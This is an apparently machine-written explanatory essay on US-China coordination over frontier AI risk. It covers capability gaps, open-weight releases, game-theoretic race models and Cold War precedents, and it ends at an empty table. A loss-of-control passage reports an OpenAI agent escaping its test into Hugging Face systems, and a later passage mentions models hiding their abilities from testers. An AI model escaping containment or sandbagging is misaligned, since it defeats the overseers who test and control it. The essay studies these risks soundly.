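# Coordination between China and the rest of the world on frontier AI risk

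## Who builds frontier AI and which risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The two countries are strategic rivals, and a model built in one country can harm people in others. Coordination on frontier AI risk means any way that China and other countries align their safety practices, from one side copying the other's precautions to a treaty with inspectors.

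### The developers and the gap between them

The leading developers are three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and newer American firms such as Thinking Machines also train large models. China has more developers, but they are smaller. Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu, as summarised in the Epoch AI newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), count six leaders there: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Together they earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion and OpenAI's was $40 billion, against $4 billion for ByteDance, the largest of the six. The gap in computing power is just as wide, partly because of American restrictions on chip sales. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as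 MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The best-known developer outside the two countries is Mistral, in Paris, but published comparisons of frontier models are mostly between American and Chinese ones.

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in money, though its size depends on who measures it and what they measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The model did worse in those tests than DeepSeek's own technical report suggests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May that the lag had averaged four months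 since January. Strictly, that figure compares models anyone can download with models their makers keep private, but the strongest downloadable models were mostly Chinese.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models only on hacking skill. It found the older private model that performed about as well as the new downloadable one and counted the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

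The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test used and on which models have just been released. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in mid-July 2026, finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a public text ranking, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American testing bodies published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, above three American flagships at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). American companies then released new models,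 and by 4 December Kimi trailed the leaders on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Interested parties pick the measure that suits them. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in scores at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, but a gap that small can still take many months to close. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. Four to nine months is a fair estimate from the evidence, and Chinese models are probably further behind on the most dangerous skills than on everyday ones.

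### Why most leading Chinese models are open-weight

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. American companies keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because its developer may disclose nothing about the training data or process.

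Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that most Chinese developers publish their weights. They do so mainly for commercial reasons. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, hosting companies abroad can run the model on their own machines, which gives Moonshot reach it could not have paid for. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes this argument in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, adding that chip scarcity makes the strategy more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. The company can still sell its own subscriptions and access. When a model is widely used, outside developers also improve it. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that other people have derived from Alibaba's Qwen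 family. The strategy also has political support. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

Open-weight releases matter for safety because nobody can take them back. A company that runs a private model can watch for abuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are out, and that users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The lag between private and open models is therefore also a warning period, because a downloadable model may be able to do within a year what a private American model can do today, without the safeguards. AISI adds that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps in hacking ability, which two private models made in April 2026.

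### Three risks that do not stop at a border

**Misuse.** A criminal or terrorist group can use a capable model to attack computer systems or to work towards a biological weapon. The group and its victims can both be outside the country that built the model. UK AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model completed it by itself in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small and badly protected networks, which are as common in China as elsewhere.

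The evidence on biology is less direct. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, and that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards. These findings show that expert help is becoming available to people whom no government has vetted, but they don't show that a novice could make a weapon.

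**Loss of control.** A system escapes control when it acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly stop it. It can then reach computers in other countries over the internet. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes a case from testing. An OpenAI agent, a model working by itself on a task, reportedly got out of its test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The responders contained it with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, takes this as a sign of how much international cooperation matters. It may equally show how much the two sides can do without cooperating, since the responders could use a freely available model without approval from officials in Beijing.

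**Escalation through error.** A conflict could also start by mistake. Xiao describes an AI system issuing a false warning, misclassifying what it sees or taking a hostile action online that nobody ordered. The other government, short of both time and trust, mistakes this for an attack and retaliates. Software security already has this ambiguity, because an accidental flaw can look like a deliberate backdoor from outside. After China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba barred its staff from using the model. Similar doubt about a power grid or a missile-warning system could provoke a far worse response than a company ban. To address the most extreme version of the danger, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety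 Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this agreement as a case where reducing a risk takes collective action.

Job losses and harm to children also worry both governments, and Xiao thinks these may be the easiest subjects for a first show of goodwill. But each country can deal with most of these problems at home, so the need for coordination is weaker.

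### Who decides on each side

Several Chinese ministries share responsibility for AI, and their influence has shifted with the leadership's confidence. According to Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, the Communist Party loosens its rules when it believes that China is behind and tightens them when it feels strong. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the national AI plan of 2017. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, originally a regulator of online content, took over as the main rule-maker and wrote the rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made catching up urgent. The commerce ministry handles trade and sanctions, and the foreign ministry handles diplomacy. All of them answer to the Party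 leadership under Xi, who asked in his July speech that AI remain "always under human control".

In the United States, the White House sets AI policy, most recently through an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security in June 2026. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which ban or require licenses for sales to foreign buyers, and houses CAISI within its standards agency. The Treasury handles talks with China. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, is preparing a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Earlier in the year, he raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry responded with an accusation of "AI hegemonism".

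Bessent discussed both trade and AI with his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, in September, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Economic officials conduct the talks, while the Cyberspace Administration and CAISI do much of the daily work of regulating and testing models, and much of the technical knowledge is in companies and universities. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and sees it in both countries.

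### Forms of coordination, by the trust they need

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration and use "cooperation" to cover both. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge a shared view or agree to pursue a common goal separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in a statement of shared intent in Seoul. They collaborate when they pursue the goal together, as the American and British safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise.

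Even this definition of coordination assumes that the parties have declared something to each other. For rivals, a broader definition is more useful, in which coordination is any process that makes one side's safety practices fit the other's, with or without an agreement. Coordination is passive when one side acts and the other observes, learns or follows for its own reasons, without negotiation.

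The forms of coordination below are ordered from those that need the least trust to those that need the most. Trust here means how much a side would lose if the other lied, cheated or took advantage.

| Form | What a side has to rely on |
|---|---|
| Acting safely alone, and perhaps being copied | Nothing from the rival |
| Learning from the rival's published practice | That the published account is sound, which the reader can often test |
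| Unofficial dialogue among scientists and former officials | That participants can speak frankly without suffering for it later |
| Official dialogue between governments | That the rival is not using the talks to stall or to gather intelligence |
| Alerts about serious incidents | That the warning is true, and that the rival will not exploit an admitted weakness |
| Shared safety research | That joint work will not leak secrets or make the rival's models stronger |
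| International bodies with real powers | That the body is competent and that no rival controls it |
| Binding limits with verification | That inspection will expose cheating without exposing everything else |

Moonshot gave an example of the first row in October. The company says that before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Maier cautions that outsiders could not check the launch figures until the weights came out. Still, Moonshot could take this step without a promise from anyone in Washington. Some in China are already open to the second row. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who can build on American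 work in alignment and security.

The order is approximate in places. An international body that only writes reports requires less of its members than an incident hotline does, and a research project on a harmless subject may be easier to start than formal talks. Verification also complicates the bottom row, because it replaces trust in a rival's word. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory, the country under observation may inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own. Members have to accept a rival's surveillance flights, but they don't have to take much on trust.

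## When a rival has reason to be careful without an agreement

A country can act safely without its rival's cooperation, but it still needs a reason to hold back while the rival may be pressing ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when it has such a reason. In the simplest game, each of two players chooses either to race or to take care, testing its models and delaying them if necessary.

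### One race with three sets of payoffs

Suppose each side gets 4 if both are careful and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 5 and the careful side gets 1. Neither knows what the other will do, so let p be the chance that the rival is careful.

A careful side gets 4 if its rival is also careful and 1 if its rival races. If the rival is careful with probability p, a careful side averages 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and a racing side averages 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing is better by 1 at every value of p, so both sides race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When people make the familiar claim that America cannot slow down because China will not, they are assuming a game of this kind.

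If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because a lead doesn't last long, racing averages 2 + p, and care is better once p exceeds one half. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each wants to cooperate if the other will, but not otherwise.

The final case restores the payoff of 5 but subtracts from the racer's payoff an expected accident loss L, which is the chance of an accident times the damage. Racing then averages 2 + 3p − L, so if L exceeds 1, care is better whatever the rival does.

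| Payoff to one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Race with accident loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Careful alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Racing alone | 5 | 3 | 5 − L |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 − L |
| Care is better when | never | p > 1/2 | L > 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, talking about intentions doesn't help by itself, because a side gains by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back. Setting an example only gives the rival a payoff of 5. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing. In the stag hunt, reassurance can be enough. If dialogue or a visible precaution raises p, the probability that the rival will be careful, from 0.4 to 0.6, care becomes the better choice without any penalty. Bad news about the rival that lowers p back to 0.4 makes racing the better choice again.

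When L exceeds 1, each side needs to know how large L is, but doesn't need to believe anything about the other's intentions. Evidence of danger, such as an accident report or a failed test, is then the most useful thing to share. Setting an example also works, because the rival can see that a precaution is worthwhile and copy it for its own reasons.

The risk of an accident deters a country from racing only to the extent that its own racing adds to its expected loss, and a loss of control could hurt both countries whoever caused it. Suppose one racer is enough to bring the full expected loss L on both sides. Being careful then avoids the loss only if the rival is careful too. If the rival races, the country suffers the loss anyway and might as well race. If p is the probability that the rival is careful and the gain from racing is 1, care is better only if p times L exceeds 1. With L at 2,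 p must be above one half, and with L at 10, above one tenth. A catastrophe that hits everyone therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country still needs some trust that the other will be careful.

By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the prize for winning is large, players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. The arithmetic above shows one way this can happen. If each side is sure the other will race, p is zero, so p times L cannot exceed 1, however large L is.

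Trust can also fall when nobody has hostile plans. In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis and notes that the problem is worst when outsiders can't tell offensive from defensive capabilities. A model that finds software flaws is a clear example, because it can help defenders repair systems or attackers break in.

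### The general condition for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general version of this calculation. They wrote about companies, but the algebra is the same for countries. Let a side get *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is rational when

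p*a* + (1 − p)*b* > p*c* + (1 − p)*d*.

Five things make this easier to satisfy:

- **High trust:** a higher p.
- **Shared upside:** a higher *a*.
- **Low exposure:** a smaller loss from cooperating alone, so a higher *b*.
- **Low advantage:** a smaller gain from exploiting the other side, so a lower *c*.
- **Shared downside:** a worse result when both defect, so a lower *d*.

Some of these are within one country's control. In the stag hunt above, raising the payoff for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the trust needed from one half to one third. A country could raise this payoff by finding precautions that take less time, or by making itself less vulnerable to a rival that gets ahead.

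The factors also affect each other. When one side shows more trust, the other has reason to do the same, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues add that close competitors find cooperation harder, because each gains more by exploiting the other's restraint. This is discouraging for two countries whose best models are months apart.

### Which game is the AI race?

Researchers disagree about whether a rival has reason to be careful without an agreement, mostly because they assign different numbers to catastrophe. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the view they oppose, set out as a table of payoffs for two countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.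 After arguing that a race would raise the risks of war, misuse and loss of control, they cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Their case therefore depends on the further claim that a country's own conduct affects whether its rival races, which a table of fixed payoffs leaves out.

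Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a trust dilemma, essentially a stag hunt. They accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. From those premises they conclude that racing is self-defeating, because it raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the system.

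A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the level of risk above which the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma and each side prefers to pause if the other does. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm if AI destroys humanity, and q the chance that the system causes that harm. If neither side builds it, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 50 percent if D equals W.

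This threshold depends on the ratio of D to W, but not on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side can lose only if its rival builds. Readers dispute the ratio in replies to the post. One points out that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing might value winning very highly. But if a losing side's badly designed AI could also cause doom, pausing can be best whatever the rival does.

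Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have the most detailed version for two states. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and assume that a racer who wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. C is the cost of losing control. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- Below a C of about 1.6, both race.
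- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if the other does.
- Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If losing the race is less disastrous, with the winner's advantage at 0.7 of its maximum, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The results change when one side is ahead. A leader that would win 88 percent of races in which both sides made the same choice pauses once C passes about 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard races until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. On these numbers, America, which is ahead, would have more reason to be careful, and China would be more tempted to exploit that caution.

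In this model, though, a leader that pauses while its rival races still wins about 62 percent of the time. The model therefore describes slower, safer development better than a complete halt, which would reduce the leader's chance of winning far more.

The answer may also depend on what the two sides are deciding. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This distinction is sensible because stopping development for a year lets a rival get well ahead, while testing a model for dangerous skills before release may take only weeks. The same two governments could have good reason to race to build larger models and still test them carefully.

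### When more information raises the danger

In the examples so far, each side has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets safety vary by degrees. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

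A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ, the importance of skill in deciding the race, is large, cutting corners gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. They do this under three assumptions about what the n teams know:

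- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1.
- If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to 1. A team far ahead can afford to be completely safe, and one that is barely ahead drops nearly all its precautions.

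For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Publishing capabilities is safer than keeping them private only where enmity is moderate and cutting corners gains a lot, as in the third row. With private knowledge, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which remains fairly common.

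The United States and China are much closer to public knowledge than to ignorance, since public rankings and tests constantly compare their AI systems. In this model, a leader becomes less careful when it learns that a rival has caught up. But the model only includes information about who is ahead. A rival that hears of an accident, or of a cheap way to prevent one, learns about L, and the finding that knowledge is dangerous doesn't extend to that kind of information.

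### What changes when the race has many rounds

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' paper choose only once, but real developers release a model, see what the other side does and choose again. Repeated choices generally make cooperation easier, because each side can reward the other's restraint and retaliate if the other shows none.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a continuous race between two firms and think that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Disaster becomes possible once the leading model is more capable than safety research can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average rate of disaster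 in a permanent race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, permanent racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace with safety is.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint then becomes stable at lower levels of danger, because a firm that grows no faster than safety research allows gives up less growth. This is a reason to share safety methods, even with a rival.

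In the middle range, the threat of a renewed race can restrain both firms, but only if they notice cheating soon enough. Developers use new AI models internally before releasing them. If this delay is long, a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, and restraint breaks down. Openness about progress mostly hurts in the 2013 model, but it helps here because the firms can react to what they learn. A long rivalry between two governments looks more like the newer model, provided each can see what the other's companies are doing.

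Even then, more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines firms that can stop for good but suspect that their rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is middling, the firms may stop at once or race to the end. In the middling case, detecting a rival's stop faster makes it less risky to wait for the other to go first, so a small increase in transparency can prevent an early stop that a large increase would restore. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and answered, "I think so." A player in a stag hunt would answer the same way, but the answer does not settle who would stop first.

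Risk that builds up over time can also reverse the result of a single round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players get 2 each per round if both are unsafe and only 1 each if both are safe, so a single round poses no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players each expect 68 times their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both would be better off if both were safe, although being unsafe still gives a player more in every round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

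### More than two players, and payoffs nobody knows

Both countries have several leading developers, so a bargain between two presidents would leave most of the competition among developers in place. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and all capabilities public, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* put the risk of disaster at 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. They also find that, for a given pool of resources, more competitors means more spending on speed and less on safety.

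A company's L can also be much smaller than its country's, because most victims of an accident would be neither its owners nor its customers. Drug companies also profit from being early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. Governments can do the same for AI. A law that makes developers pay for the harm they cause raises their L, and the United States and China can each pass one without the other's consent.

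Roussel and colleagues note that the need to win elections may also lead an American administration to make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

The greatest weakness of all these models is that nobody knows the payoffs. The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. A state also acts on the risk it perceives, so if Beijing believes L is 2 and Washington believes it is 0.5, Beijing is careful, Washington races, and Beijing gets the worst payoff in the table. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising and point to expert warnings, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which weakens their evidence.

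### Does the winner take all?

The size of the prize matters most for the payoff from racing while the rival is careful. If the first country to build AGI could dominate all others, that payoff would be very high, and being careful while the rival races would be terrible. The case for expecting such dominance is that AGI could do the work of scientists and engineers, including AI research. Each system would then help build a better one, and a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming economic and military advantage.

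Some models assume such a prize. Abraham and colleagues suppose that exactly one country develops AGI. They find that countries accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that cooperation becomes more stable when the risk is greater. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone therefore becomes less secure, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. This result largely follows from the choice of formula, which has no term for a disaster that hits both sides.

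Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first in AI would let a country dominate others. A country might need to be far ahead to do so, and such a lead is hard to keep. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs, and at current levels of security a determined state can steal the leader's model. Military strength also depends on having factories and large numbers of weapons, which better software can't supply quickly. Askell and colleagues add that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers because they learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. AI development may also have no end point at which one competitor has won.

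Some of these objections are less reassuring than they sound. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a country falling behind to consider sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. The risk of such attacks makes victory less certain, but it also makes racing more dangerous for everyone.

Experience so far supports the doubters. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite having far less computing power, so racing alone has produced a fairly short lead. This could change if AI takes over most AI research, because a lead of a few months would then represent much more progress. The payoff for racing alone would move back from 3 towards 5 at the same time as accidents became more harmful.

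## Leading by example as a form of coordination

When one side acts carefully for its own reasons, it can change the other side's behavior without negotiation. This passive coordination can happen in four ways, each of which requires something different from the rival.

A developer can show that a safeguard is affordable by adopting it first. Precautions often look financially ruinous until somebody tries them. If a company spends weeks testing a model and still keeps its customers, competitors can better estimate what the testing would cost them. They don't have to trust the company, because they can see its release dates and sales.

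When a rival wants a safeguard but doesn't know how to build it, published methods are more useful than a good example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Engineers in Hangzhou could build something similar without asking OpenAI or the US or Chinese government.

One side can also hold back from something it could do, hoping the other will do the same. Such a signal builds trust, so it matters most in a stag hunt. It is also the easiest of the four to dismiss as a trick.

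Finally, customers, regulators and scientists who get used to a precaution begin to expect it from everyone. In 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive missile tests against satellites, which fill orbits with debris. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Sarah Erickson counts 54 companies in 17 countries that have endorsed the pledge. Russia and China haven't joined, so this route is no quicker than the others. But a foreign bank that asked every AI supplier for a safety report would put the same pressure on Alibaba as on Google.

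### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington, has turned this idea into a policy he calls "AI safety in parallel". He published it in July in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), after Presidents Trump and Xi had met in Beijing and the two countries had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The policy rests on four premises.

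**The decisions that matter most are domestic.** Each country reduces the risk from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. In the race game's terms, Sheehan assumes that the accident loss L is large enough to make care worthwhile against any rival. This is plausible for a model that might attack its own developer's network, but less so for a catastrophe that either country could cause alone, where taking care still requires some trust in the rival.

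Coordination does not require the two sides to trust each other, which Sheehan also thinks is unrealistic. He wants them to share warnings about new threats and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, which the recipient can judge on their merits. Some of this knowledge would also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

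**Technical exchanges can show each side how well the other understands a risk, but not what it intends to do.** If a Chinese official says that his government takes some risk "very seriously", American officials can't simply take his word. But they can usually tell from a long technical conversation whether he and his colleagues have thought about the problem. If he can explain how his testers catch a model that hides its abilities, he has evidently done some work on it. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, each side will assume that the other has abandoned safety altogether.

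This is a sensible use of dialogue, but a government can fully understand a risk and still decide to take it. Sheehan accepts this and says that dialogue must be combined with a hard look at the other side's interests.

Sheehan argues that China should not offer more safety work in return for looser American export controls, and he would walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. AI safety keeps changing and needs sustained effort, he reasons, which a grudging concession won't produce. This premise also follows from his first one, because a country that is careful in its own interest doesn't need anything in return.

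Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough. The approach includes talks, but they only help each country get better at what it already has reason to do.

### Osgood's unilateral steps

The signalling route has an older theory behind it. In a talk summarised in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, said that every move by one Cold War power produced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image" on the other side. He thought that the two sides could copy each other's conciliatory moves in the same way.

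Osgood called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, describes how it works:

1. State plainly that the policy has changed.
2. Take a step that the rival will notice but that doesn't endanger your own security.
3. Challenge the rival to take a step of its own. Don't demand a particular one, because a suspicious opponent will think you are asking too much.
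4. If the rival responds, take a somewhat larger step.
5. If it doesn't, keep taking small ones until the change is impossible to deny.
6. If it does something hostile, respond firmly enough to show that you aren't weak, but leave room for further progress.

The fifth instruction separates Osgood's method from simple tit for tat. A suspicious rival will probably misread the first friendly gesture, so a side that stops after one attempt learns very little.

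### Kennedy's test halt in 1963

President Kennedy knew Osgood's work, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013). On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union stopped jamming foreign radio so that its citizens could hear the speech, and Pravda and Izvestia printed it in full. The Soviet Union also paused its own tests without announcing the pause.

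Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within about six weeks they completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Over the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines in Central Europe. Bunn notes that the two sides consulted informally before each of these later steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

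Several things made the halt easy to match. The Cuban crisis, by then over, had frightened both governments, and Kennedy's team had sounded out the Soviets before the speech. Atmospheric tests were spreading fallout that contaminated even mothers' milk. Other countries could detect these tests, so cheating would have been hard to hide. Neither side gave up much, since both could continue testing underground. The hotline and the treaty required negotiation as well as example, so only the opening move and the later cutbacks count as leading by example.

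Similar halts in nuclear testing failed both before and after 1963. The Soviet Union proposed one in March 1958, and it took effect seven months later, after many hurried tests, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a history by the American defence research group CNA. The halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

American officials still remembered this in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev began a halt to Soviet tests that lasted 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time. Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for continuing. Washington was halfway through modernising its nuclear forces, and President Reagan believed that the Soviets had already finished the tests they needed. Gorbachev had also told Reagan only a day before he told the world, which made the offer look like propaganda. The Soviet halt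 did help to revive talks on testing.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts to American nuclear forces, which he intended to make whether or not Moscow responded. Gorbachev replied eight days later. Most of the cuts concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield.

| | United States, 27 September | Soviet Union, 5 October |
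|---|---|---|
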